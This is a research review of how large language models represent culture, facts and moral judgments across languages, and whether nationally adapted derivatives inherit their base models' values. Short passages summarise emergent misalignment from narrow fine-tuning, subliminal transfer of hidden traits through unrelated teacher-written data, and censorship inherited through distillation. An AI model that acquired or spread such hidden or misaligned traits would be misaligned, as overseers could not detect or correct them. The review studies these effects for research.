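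Steering provides better evidence that a model can represent a culture separately from a language. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B the same questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and computed the average difference between the model's internal states. Both versions are in the same language, so most of the language's contribution cancels out. They then added a multiple of this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's state while it answered other questions. Vectors computed from English prompts also worked in other languages. They raised the share of answers that fitted the local culture from 55% to 78% for Russia, but only from 62% to 66% for Bangladesh.

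Most questions offered one American and one local answer, so a vector could succeed partly by steering the model away from American answers. Even a vector averaged from other cultures helped somewhat. It also helped when the options came from several cultures, so avoiding American answers is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Some features found with sparse autoencoders match cultural regions. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand share features in Gemma 2 9B, and that features about China dominate the group. A model like this that is adapted to Japanese might therefore start with a representation of Japan that leans towards China. But the features' labels come from automatic descriptions, and a feature labelled "Chinese geographical locations" may respond more to place names than to Chinese culture.

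### Knowing a culture's norms and answering by them

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky and colleagues use this example to show that a model can encode cultural knowledge without using it by default. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B chose the local answer about 37 percentage points more often when an English prompt named the country than when the prompt's language was the only clue to it.

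The same distinction applies to norms, since a model can know that most people in a country disapprove of something and still express approval when asked for its own view. The neuron studies test only whether the model knows a country's norms. The etiquette test names a country and asks whether someone's behaviour fits its norms, and the survey test tells the model to answer as a person from a given country. Neither test shows which norms a model applies when the prompt doesn't mention a country.

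The evidence is weaker for knowledge of norms than for everyday facts. Switching off the general culture neurons significantly lowered the survey score in only three of the six models that Yamamoto and colleagues tested, and switching off the neurons for a single country had no clear effect on etiquette questions about that country. When the researchers selected neurons using etiquette questions instead, only 1,347 of about 8,000 were also in the original set. Yet switching off either set lowered Gemma's etiquette score by a similar amount, to 50.7% for the original set and 49.7% for the new one. Knowledge of facts and norms may therefore depend on some of the same neurons, or the etiquette questions may only require knowledge of facts.

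The steering experiments come closer to how a model answers by default, but they mostly involve names, cities and customs. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design better suited to studying values. It presents a dilemma with two responses at opposite ends of a cultural scale and computes the steering vector from the difference between the responses. The dilemmas name no country, so the vector can't simply represent facts about one.

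### Late layers or middle layers?

If Namazifard and Galke are right that culture neurons are mostly in the upper layers, leaving the middle layers unchanged would not be enough to preserve a base model's cultural knowledge. Adaptation that changed only the late layers could replace much of it. But Yamamoto and colleagues found culture neurons mainly in the early and middle feed-forward layers of all six models they studied. In that case, an adapted model with unchanged middle layers would probably keep much of its base model's knowledge of various cultures, including the culture of the country adapting it.

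Other studies also disagree about the location:

| Study | Model | Where it finds culture |
|---|---|---|
| Namazifard and Galke | four base models | mostly upper layers |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | six instruction-tuned models | early to middle layers |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | layers 23 to 30 of 42 |

The difference in tests may explain part of the conflict, as it may for LAPE and CRANE. Perplexity would reveal late neurons that help a model write the name of a dish or a festival, while multiple-choice questions would mainly reveal earlier neurons that recall the relevant fact. Applying both methods to the same model, with written answers in English, would test this.

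Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *CulTrace*, suggest that a model identifies a culture in stages. They trained a second model to describe what each layer of the first one represents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the descriptions first named the right country at layer 12.8 on average for questions about China, and at layer 21.9 for Algeria. Before that, they often named a wider region or another country. Japan was the most common wrong answer for every country, but this bias could come from the model that writes the descriptions as well as from Llama.

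Late layers may also determine whether a model's cultural knowledge reaches its output. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which traced knowledge of mythology in 18 open models, attributes cultural bias to the suppression of such knowledge when the model produces its output. If so, a derivative with new late layers might express local knowledge that its base model had but rarely used. Llama 2 showed a similar shift between layers, favouring September for the start of the Japanese school year before its later layers produced April.

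No published study appears to have traced culture neurons from a base model into a version adapted to a new language. The nearest evidence comes from Yamamoto and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemma on two English language-understanding tasks while updating about 10% of its weights. Cultural scores fell when they updated the parts with the most culture neurons, and hardly changed when they updated parts with none. Further training can evidently damage cultural knowledge even when the new text is unrelated to culture, but the experiment didn't test text from another culture.

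A direct test would be to locate the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with English questions and switch off the same ones in Llama-eus-8B. BLEnD covers neither the Basque Country nor Japan, so researchers would first have to write questions about the culture the model was adapted to. They would also need dilemmas that name no country, because an adapted model could learn a lot about Basque customs and still answer according to its base model's norms.

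## Do a model's facts and moral judgments agree across languages?

Models often give different answers to the same question in different languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025), for example, Llama 2 answered "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. This may seem surprising if the middle layers represent meaning in much the same way for every language, because a question and its translation should then get the same answer.

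Agreement between languages doesn't prove that a model has a shared core in its middle layers, because the model may have learned the same answer separately from similar text in each language. Disagreement doesn't rule out a shared core either, because the early layers could process the two versions of a question differently, or the late layers could express the same answer wrongly.

### Measuring whether facts agree

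An older measure of factual consistency divides the number of questions a model answers correctly in both languages by the number it answers correctly in at least one. The score depends heavily on accuracy. If a model gets 20% of the questions right in Greek and 60% in English, the score can't exceed a third, even if the model knows in English everything it knows in Greek. The measure also ignores shared mistakes, which can be just as good a sign that the model uses the same knowledge in both languages.

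Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced RankC to avoid both problems. Each question comes with about ten candidate answers, which the model ranks by probability in each language. RankC compares the two rankings:

consistency = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

Here N is the number of candidates, and P@j is the share of the top j candidates in one language that are also among the top j in the other. The weights add up to one and emphasise the top of the list:

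wⱼ = e^(N−j) ÷ [e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + 1]

With three candidates, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a model ranks Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo in that order as the capital of China in English, but puts Shanghai first and Beijing second in Greek. P@1 is then 0, and P@2 and P@3 are both 1, so the consistency is 0.33. If both languages put Beijing first and swapped only Shanghai and Tokyo, the consistency would be 0.88. The RankC score for two languages is the average consistency over all questions.

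Qi and colleagues compared how a model ranks candidate answers to the same question in different languages, using about 6,800 questions in 17 languages. For the three-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, agreement averaged only 25% across all language pairs, not far above the 16% or so expected from two random rankings of ten candidates. Some pairs scored much higher, including English with French or Spanish, and Russian with Ukrainian. A fivefold increase in BLOOM's size raised the average by only about two points.

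They also edited a model's weights to change a few facts in English. The new facts carried over only to languages with a high RankC score with English. The sample was small, but the result is some evidence that a high score can reflect shared storage rather than just similar training text.

These models are small and old by current standards, but the problem persists. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that models often failed to transfer facts from one language to another. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports unstable answers in four newer models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), inconsistency has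 moved to new tasks as models have improved, and is more common for rarer facts. RankC is still used, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

Some apparent inconsistency between languages is only random variation between answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in Welsh 70% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 30%. Two runs of the same question will disagree 42% of the time. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* reports that this variation between runs is significantly higher in languages with less training text. A fair comparison therefore needs several answers per language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* used 20 answers per question and compared the distributions.

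### Where factual answers go wrong

Wang and colleagues traced errors through the layers of Llama 2 7B and the smallest BLOOM. Their dataset has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as a country's capital or a person's religion. They tested Llama 2 in 12 of the languages and BLOOM in 7.

To see what each layer represents, researchers compared Llama 2's states for questions in different languages. The states for "the capital of Canada" and "the official language of Spain" became less alike around layer 9, while those for "the capital of Canada" and "the capital of Spain" became less alike only from about layer 12. The model therefore seems to identify the relation first and the particular answer later. Under the logit lens, the right answer rose in the rankings from layer 12 to layer 28, both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English word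 fell in the rankings while the word in the question's language kept rising.

When Llama 2 answered a factual question correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, its middle layers looked much the same as when it succeeded. The correct answer rose in rank as usual, and its English form often ranked first. A wrong answer overtook it only in the final layers. In the Canadian example, "Ottawa" ranked first in the middle layers, but the model then answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

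Wang and colleagues then replaced the last layers with a linear function fitted to 25 correctly answered questions per relation. In Llama 2, the function took over from layer 30 of 32, and average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM, it rose from 43.2% to 51.7%. These gains suggest that the skipped layers were probably causing some of the errors. But the function reduced errors by only about 15% in each model. Some of the remaining errors must concern facts that the model doesn't know in any language, and others may arise before the last layers.

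*PolyFact* (2026) describes a similar failure. In one example, a model answering a Spanish question ranked "London" highly in its later layers but failed to produce "Londres". After further training that rewarded consistent answers, "Londres" rose in rank at an earlier layer and overtook "London".

A model that answers a Spanish question with "London" instead of "Londres" has the right fact in the wrong language, although strict scoring may count this as a factual mistake. *CoCo-CoLa* (Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) therefore measures separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is in the right language. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models to answer questions in seven languages. Of the questions a model got right in at least one of two languages, it got about 60% right in both. For comparison, if a model got 45% of questions right in each language and its correct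 answers in one were unrelated to those in the other, this figure would be only 29%. The researchers also found that training only the final layers of an English-tuned model on French made it answer in French about as reliably and accurately as a model fully fine-tuned on French.

A model can also answer a question that requires more than one fact correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B for the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian.

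To find the cause, Sun and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to the answer. The neurons for the United States served several languages, but an attention head that drew on them in English used neurons for Canada in Italian. When the researchers amplified the American neurons and suppressed the Canadian ones, the model also answered "Washington" in Italian. Its original error was picking the wrong country, not mistranslating the answer into Italian.

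Sun and colleagues conclude that such failures come from misdirected attention and not from missing knowledge. As a further test, they trained different parts of the model on 2,000 Japanese examples. The table shows accuracy on questions that need several facts:

| Part trained | Japanese | English | Arabic | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 23.0% | 11.6% | 15.3% |
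| All weights | 22.4% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 15.2% |
| "Bottom" 100 attention heads | 17.1% | 26.7% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| 40 most important attention heads | 20.3% | 27.4% | 13.6% | 18.6% |

The "bottom" heads apparently mattered least to the answers, yet training them gave two-thirds of the average gain, so much of the improvement didn't depend on finding the misdirected heads. The model also improved in English, where attention supposedly already worked. Even in English it got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, so many of its errors must have causes that can't be found by comparing them with successful English answers.

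A model's answers can also differ across languages because of how it represents the names in a question. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently unless they represent the names in it similarly across languages. Prompts that aligned the names also made the answers more consistent. A model adapted with a new vocabulary could therefore become more or less consistent, since the new tokens may change how it processes names.

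### Moral judgments in up to 107 languages

Moral questions are harder to interpret, because there may be no right answer to check against and speakers of different languages may really disagree.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) is the study with the most languages. The researchers gave 19 models 460 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car has lost its brakes and can spare only one of two groups. They used Google Translate to produce the text in 107 languages. For each language, they recorded how often a model spared people over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over those of low status.

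These preferences varied considerably between languages. The standard deviation across languages, apparently in percentage points, ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B, and was 19.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals in one group of languages, including Georgian and Filipino, and always favoured people in the others. In another group, including Hungarian and Kazakh, it showed almost no preference for fit people over less fit ones. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used the same kind of dilemma and also found that a single model's biases varied between languages.

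Some of the variation between languages probably comes from wording rather than the language itself, because translating a prompt also rewords it. Jin and colleagues reworded the prompt in five ways within each of 14 languages, and the two Llama 3 models they tested gave the same answer to any two wordings only 81% of the time.

In a newer study, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, compare models' judgments with those of people. The current version covers 13 open models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four datasets has judgments collected from people in each language, so there was no need to translate it. The table gives the models' F1 scores on this dataset, where 1 is a perfect match with the majority of those people:

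| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The models therefore came closest to human judgments in English, even though each language had its own standard. On a set of Chinese dilemmas with Chinese judgments, they did slightly better in Russian (0.51) than in Chinese. These scores don't measure whether a model gives the same answer in two languages, and low scores may partly reflect poor comprehension. If the dataset has two equally common answers, a model that always gave the same one would score 0.33, about what the models scored in Hindi.

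The models' stated reasons differed less across languages than their judgments did. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B classify the reasoning of Qwen 3.5 27B. Reasoning about consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common. The researchers take this as a sign of shared moral abstractions. But a model's written reasons don't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer, and an expert checked the classification on only 40 texts, all in English or Hindi.

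The models also wrote their reasoning in the language of the question, so it is hard to tell whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning affected the judgment. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) makes the same criticism of most cross-language tests. Asking a question in Hindi and having the model reason in English, and the reverse, would separate the two effects.

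### Why 88% agreement can mean little

Suppose a model answers yes or no to 100 dilemmas in English and in Japanese, with these results:

| | Yes in Japanese | No in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in English | 84 | 6 |
| No in English | 6 | 4 |

The answers agree on 88 dilemmas, which sounds impressive. But the model answers yes 90% of the time in each language, so the answers would often match even if they were unrelated. The expected agreement by chance is:

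0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the model achieves:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here 0.33 is a fairer summary than 88%, because only four of the ten dilemmas that got a "no" in English also got one in Japanese, as the table shows. If the model had answered yes to half of the dilemmas in each language, 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

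In Jin and colleagues' rewording test, 81% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.56, using a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. They also found that GPT-4o mini always spared people over animals. Its answers to such dilemmas would agree perfectly in any two languages, but that agreement wouldn't show that it weighed the details of each dilemma the same way in both.

Kappa can be unstable when nearly all the answers are the same. If the model had answered "no" in both languages on two more dilemmas, with the totals for each language unchanged, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.56. It is therefore better to report the whole table and include dilemmas on which the model's answers are more evenly divided. Agreement between rewordings in one language is a useful baseline. If kappa is 0.56 between rewordings and 0.50 between languages, changing the language has added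 little disagreement.

### Agreement without shared weights, and disagreement above a shared core

Even a high kappa can't show that two languages share a core. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence, although the models it tests are older and don't generate text. It compares the multilingual model XLM-R with five models that other teams had each trained mainly for one language: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English or German.

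To score an action, they inserted its verb into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and averaged the model's representations of those questions. The direction along which these averages varied most roughly separated good actions from bad ones, and an action's position along it was its moral score.

Within XLM-R, the correlation between scores in two languages ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, with an average of 0.89. Between the five separate models, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, with an average of 0.90. Scores from models that shared no weights therefore agreed about as closely as scores in different languages from a single model. Part of this agreement may come from fine-tuning, because the researchers had trained all the models on versions of the same English dataset. The actions were also not chosen to reveal cultural differences. Still, the result shows that scores in different languages can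 agree closely without shared middle layers.

Some results suggested influence from English. German and Chinese scores correlated more strongly with English scores within XLM-R (0.95 and 0.94) than between the separate models (0.89 and 0.91). Scores on a questionnaire about moral principles differed by language, but the differences did not match those between people in the corresponding countries.

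Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for phrases that also occurred in the model's moral reasoning. Most of the matching documents with a known web address were in the same language as the answer (89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). The model could have learned similar moral reasoning from separate texts in each language, but this result is weak evidence for that, because a Chinese answer will mostly share phrases with Chinese text wherever the model learned the underlying idea.

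Disagreement between languages isn't reliable evidence against a shared core either. Suppose the middle layers give a dilemma the same score, s, in both languages, and the late layers add a bias, b, towards the word for "yes". The model answers yes if s + b is above zero. If b is 0 in English and 1 in Japanese, every dilemma with a score between −1 and 0 gets "no" in English and "yes" in Japanese. Researchers could check for this by ranking the dilemmas by the probability of "yes" in each language. If only b differs, the two rankings will match.

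A model may also misread a sentence. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a positive moral score, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word, but it gave the English phrase "Pure poison" a negative score. Without checking for such cases, a researcher might mistake poor comprehension for a difference in values.

### Asking both models in both languages

To find out what adaptation does to a model's judgments, researchers can ask the base model and its derivative the same questions in both languages. With Llama 2 and Swallow, this would give four sets of answers and four useful comparisons:

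| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 in English and in Japanese | disagreement that existed before adaptation |
| Llama 2 and Swallow, both in Japanese | a change in the new language |
| Llama 2 and Swallow, both in English | a change that also affects the old language |
| Swallow in English and in Japanese | disagreement that adaptation left or created |

Suppose Llama 2 answers yes to 60% of the dilemmas in both languages. If Swallow answers yes to 40% in Japanese and 59% in English, adaptation has changed its judgments mainly in Japanese, perhaps only through the late layers. If the figures are 40% and 41%, adaptation has probably changed something the model uses for both languages. Researchers should also compare the answers question by question, because opposite changes can cancel out in the totals.

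The design needs a third model to show whether Llama 2 and Swallow agree because Swallow inherited Llama 2's judgments. Hämmerl and colleagues' separate models had an average correlation of 0.90, so the same correlation between Llama 2 and Swallow would not by itself show inheritance. A Japanese model trained from scratch, such as LLM-jp, would provide a baseline. If Swallow's Japanese answers were much closer to Llama 2's than LLM-jp's were, inheritance would be a more likely explanation. The three models would also have to understand the questions roughly equally well, which researchers could check with factual questions about the same scenarios.

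Jinnai tested Qwen3 8B and the newer Swallow on moral questions only in Japanese, which covers half of this design. Swallow matched Japanese judgments much better than its base model did. Repeating the tests in English would show whether adaptation changed Swallow's judgments in general or only those it gives in Japanese.

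## Does a similar middle mean inherited values?

A derivative can have middle layers much like its base model's without having the base model's values. To get from one to the other, the inheritance argument needs three premises:

1. Adaptation leaves the middle layers doing what they did in the base model.
2. The middle layers compute the model's moral and political judgments.
3. Neither the late layers nor later training changes those judgments.

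Nobody seems to have shown that all three premises hold for any one derived model, and the one about where judgments form has the least support. Yet models do keep some traits of the models they come from, and the best evidence for this doesn't depend on the middle layers.

### What a similarity score can miss

Evidence on whether the middle layers keep their function is mixed. Continued pretraining changed Gemma's middle layers enough to harm reading comprehension, while Tran and colleagues exchanged half of the parameters between other base models and their derivatives with almost no loss. Computing CKA, which scores how alike two sets of internal states are, can't settle the matter for a particular derivative, because a layer can get a nearly perfect score after losing the feature that matters.

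In the earlier example with two directions, training replaced the content of the weaker one, which had 1% of the stronger one's variance, and CKA was still 0.9999. For any ratio r between the two variances, the score is:

CKA = 1 ÷ (1 + r²)

Even with a ratio of 10%, it is 0.99. A model's states also have to represent a text's topic, grammar and wording, so the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable action could easily account for only a small part of the variation.

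Reversing a feature doesn't lower CKA. Suppose a feature is positive when the model classifies an action as acceptable, and a later layer turns positive values into "yes" and negative ones into "no". The feature is 2 for one dilemma and −1 for another. CKA uses only products of states, and this feature contributes 2 × (−1) = −2 to the product for the two dilemmas. If training flips the feature's sign, the values become −2 and 1, but their product is still −2. The same is true of every other pair of dilemmas, so CKA is exactly 1. But the later layer, whose weights haven't changed, now produces "no" for the first dilemma and "yes" for the second. SVCCA wouldn't detect the reversal either, because it ignores the sign of the directions it matches.

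Ordinary training probably wouldn't reverse a feature so neatly, because the later layers would start to make worse predictions and further training would correct them. But that correction depends on the new text. If hardly any of the text requires the feature, training would do little to restore it.

A low CKA score isn't conclusive either. If two directions start with equal variance and training makes the states ten times larger along one of them, CKA falls to 0.71. A layer that uses only the other direction could still produce the same outputs as before.

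Masip and colleagues criticise CKA on similar grounds, since it can't detect when later layers no longer use a rotated feature correctly. A partial remedy is to train a simple classifier on the base model's states, such as one that separates acceptable from unacceptable actions, and apply it unchanged to the derivative. If the feature had flipped, the classifier would get nearly every action wrong. But the later layers may have learned to use the feature in its new form, so it would still be necessary to test the derivative's answers.

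Small changes inside a model can also have wide effects on its behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples makes it behave badly in general. According to Kassem and colleagues, training on risky financial advice can have this effect. They cite evidence that the internal changes behind such behaviour are often small and confined to a few places, and that the directions that produce it already exist in the base model, with fine-tuning only activating them more reliably. Two models could therefore have the same features in their middle layers and still make different judgments, because a feature that is mostly inactive in one is active in the other.

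These models show that the size of an internal change is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. But they were trained specifically to produce a particular behaviour, so they aren't evidence that training on text in a new language would have such an effect.

### Traits that pass between related models

If values sat in the middle layers, we would expect inherited traits to depend on those layers. The clearest examples of traits passing between models come from research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which a "teacher" model with a strong preference for some animal writes text that doesn't mention animals, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on this text comes to prefer the same animal.

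Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and gave a theoretical reason why a common starting point should matter. If the teacher and student begin with the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction that matches how the teacher's weights changed, so the student picks up other traits too.

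Tang and colleagues tested which parts of a common origin are necessary. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers released versions with different initial weights and training text. A run counted as a success if the student's preference for the animal was stronger than that of every control student, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of successful runs and the median gain among them, in percentage points:

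| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: they are the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of the text, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: they are the same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not the training text | 37% | 2.1 |
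| OLMo: training text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same model. But it was possible without any shared property, and in OLMo, models that shared only their initial weights showed no more transfer than models that shared nothing. Some similarities between related models may therefore come from their training text. So a national model could have values similar to another model's because both learned from mostly the same web pages, even if neither was derived from the other.

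Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in Qwen2.5 7B and found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of small added matrices. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the prompt began with the same introductory sentences as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. The builders of Swallow and Llama-eus-8B trained all the weights, so the Qwen finding is a reason not to assume that the effect would be strong in national models.

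Nief and colleagues also looked for the part of the student that carried the preference. They could restore the effect by switching on the trained changes only in the feed-forward parts of the first half of the model, and only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. The preference therefore depended more on early processing than on a store of preferences in the middle, although the first half includes some layers that other studies would call middle layers.

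Subliminal learning differs from language adaptation because a student learns from text its teacher wrote, while a derivative learns mostly from text by speakers of the new language. Subliminal learning would be more relevant if builders used the base model, or an assistant made from it, to write training examples. The traits of the model that wrote them might then pass to the derivative even after the builders had removed everything objectionable from the examples. Political restrictions can also spread through training on another model's output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherited its censorship. A country could therefore import foreign restrictions through its training data, whatever base model it chose.

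### A forgotten language in the lowest layers

The speech-recognition study *Lost but not erased* is closer to language adaptation because it follows one model as it switches between languages. The researchers wanted to know why people adopted abroad as children can relearn the sounds of a birth language they no longer speak or understand. They trained models on German, French or English, then abruptly switched them to another of the three. After a switch from German to French, a model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German sentence from the audio fell to 25.9% within 4,000 training steps, about the same as with shuffled audio.

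But the model kept a trace of German. Its internal states for German speech were closer to a German model's than were those of a model trained only on French. The trace lasted through thousands more steps of French training, almost entirely in the lowest four of the encoder's 12 layers. When the researchers trained the model on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had never been trained on German. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so the benefit came specifically from the earlier German. Swapping the lowest layers with those of the French-only model reduced this advantage more than swapping higher ones.

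The result supports the general idea that a model's origins can leave lasting traces that don't show in its behaviour. But it fits poorly with the claim that values survive in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the lowest layers resist change because all the others depend on them, while training can replace higher-level content more easily. If language models work the same way, moral judgments, which presumably draw on high-level content, would be among the easier things to overwrite.

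The comparison is limited because the speech models trained for at most 8,400 steps on their first language and far longer on the second. Llama 2 learned from about twenty times as much text before its adaptation to Japanese as during it, so more of its higher-level content may survive. But longer initial training didn't always leave a stronger trace. In three of the four language switches the researchers compared on this point, the trace was strongest after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 steps in the first language and slightly weaker after more.

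### Does later training override the base model's values?

Even if a derivative's middle layers kept producing the base model's judgments, instruction tuning could change the answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals while training the models on example conversations, they asked them the same 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

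The models' stances changed early and depended heavily on the training data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its highest level after 9% of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly raised the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

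Models then usually go through preference training, which rewards the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this rarely changes the stances much, because the two answers in common datasets tend to express similar values. But some of the changes they report weren't small, such as the 0.27 increase in the probability of a supportive stance on climate change under one method, SimPO. Preference training could also reshape the model's stances when they made the paired answers differ clearly in values.

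*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a base model's values can survive later training. A reward model is a language model retrained to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every word in its vocabulary. The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

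These reward models differed in developer and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons between answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then barely changed. Reducing it substantially took around 100,000 comparisons or more, and in an exploratory test with Qwen, a gap remained even with that many. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, so Meta's and Google's instruction tuning had not removed it either.

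These results don't contradict those of Bhatia and colleagues, who measured how far each model's answers moved, while Christian and colleagues measured whether two models still differed after the same training. Two models can both become more neutral about immigration and still differ in whether they rank freedom above love.

For builders of national models, this shows that the choice of base model can affect values even when all later training is the same. But it doesn't show that the effect would survive continued pretraining, because the experiment trained only small matrices added to the reward models, on a tiny amount of text compared with Swallow's 100 billion tokens. Christian and colleagues didn't trace the preferences to particular layers, and they say that finding out how models inherit values will require tools that examine their internals.

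### Comparing a derivative's values with its base model's

Researchers can test for inherited values by asking a base model and its derivative the same questions, but they can easily mistake the effects of instruction tuning for those of the new language. A base model without instruction tuning often continues a question instead of answering it, so researchers tend to compare instruction-tuned versions. Any difference could then come from the conversations each developer used for tuning. For example, Swallow's gain over Qwen3 on Japanese moral judgments could come from those conversations rather than from the additional training on Japanese.

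Tuning can also raise a score without changing any values. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from the World Values Survey. After this training, the base model did better on tests related to culture and the instruction-tuned version did worse, but both gave fewer invalid answers. The paper concludes that the training mainly taught the model to follow instructions, not necessarily to understand cultural values. A comparison between a base model and its derivative should therefore report invalid answers separately.

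The closest thing to a controlled comparison seems to be an experiment in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,623 prompts, mostly from real users, on subjects where Arab and Western expectations differ, such as family and religious practice. Native Arabic speakers rated six models' answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained an automatic scorer on these ratings. They then gave several base models the same culture-neutral instruction tuning instead of tuning designed for Arab users.

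Every model's score fell, and the Arabic-focused model's fell most. With only its Arabic pretraining and the neutral tuning, it scored lower than a Western base model with that model's own instruction tuning. Arabic text alone evidently wasn't enough to make a model answer as Arab users expected, and much of the Arabic-focused model's apparent cultural alignment had come from tuning. This is evidence against the idea that training on local text replaces foreign values with local ones. It doesn't directly show that foreign values survived, because the scores also depend on factual accuracy and the comparison wasn't between a derivative and its own base.

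Among the finished models, accuracy and values clearly varied separately. Google's Gemini 3.1 and the Arabic-focused Fanar 2.0 had almost identical average scores, 3.84 and 3.83, but raters often marked them down for different reasons. When raters gave Gemini a low score, 28% of their explanations mentioned a secular or Western framing and only 6% mentioned errors of fact or scripture. For Fanar, 6% mentioned such framing and 29% mentioned such errors.

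A short instruction could also change the results considerably. Asking Gemini to answer according to Arab cultural norms raised its score to 4.57, higher than any Arabic-focused model's. A general instruction to be helpful and objective lowered the score of the Arabic-focused Allam-7B by 0.68. Giving a base model and its derivative different instructions could therefore create or hide a difference larger than the one under study.

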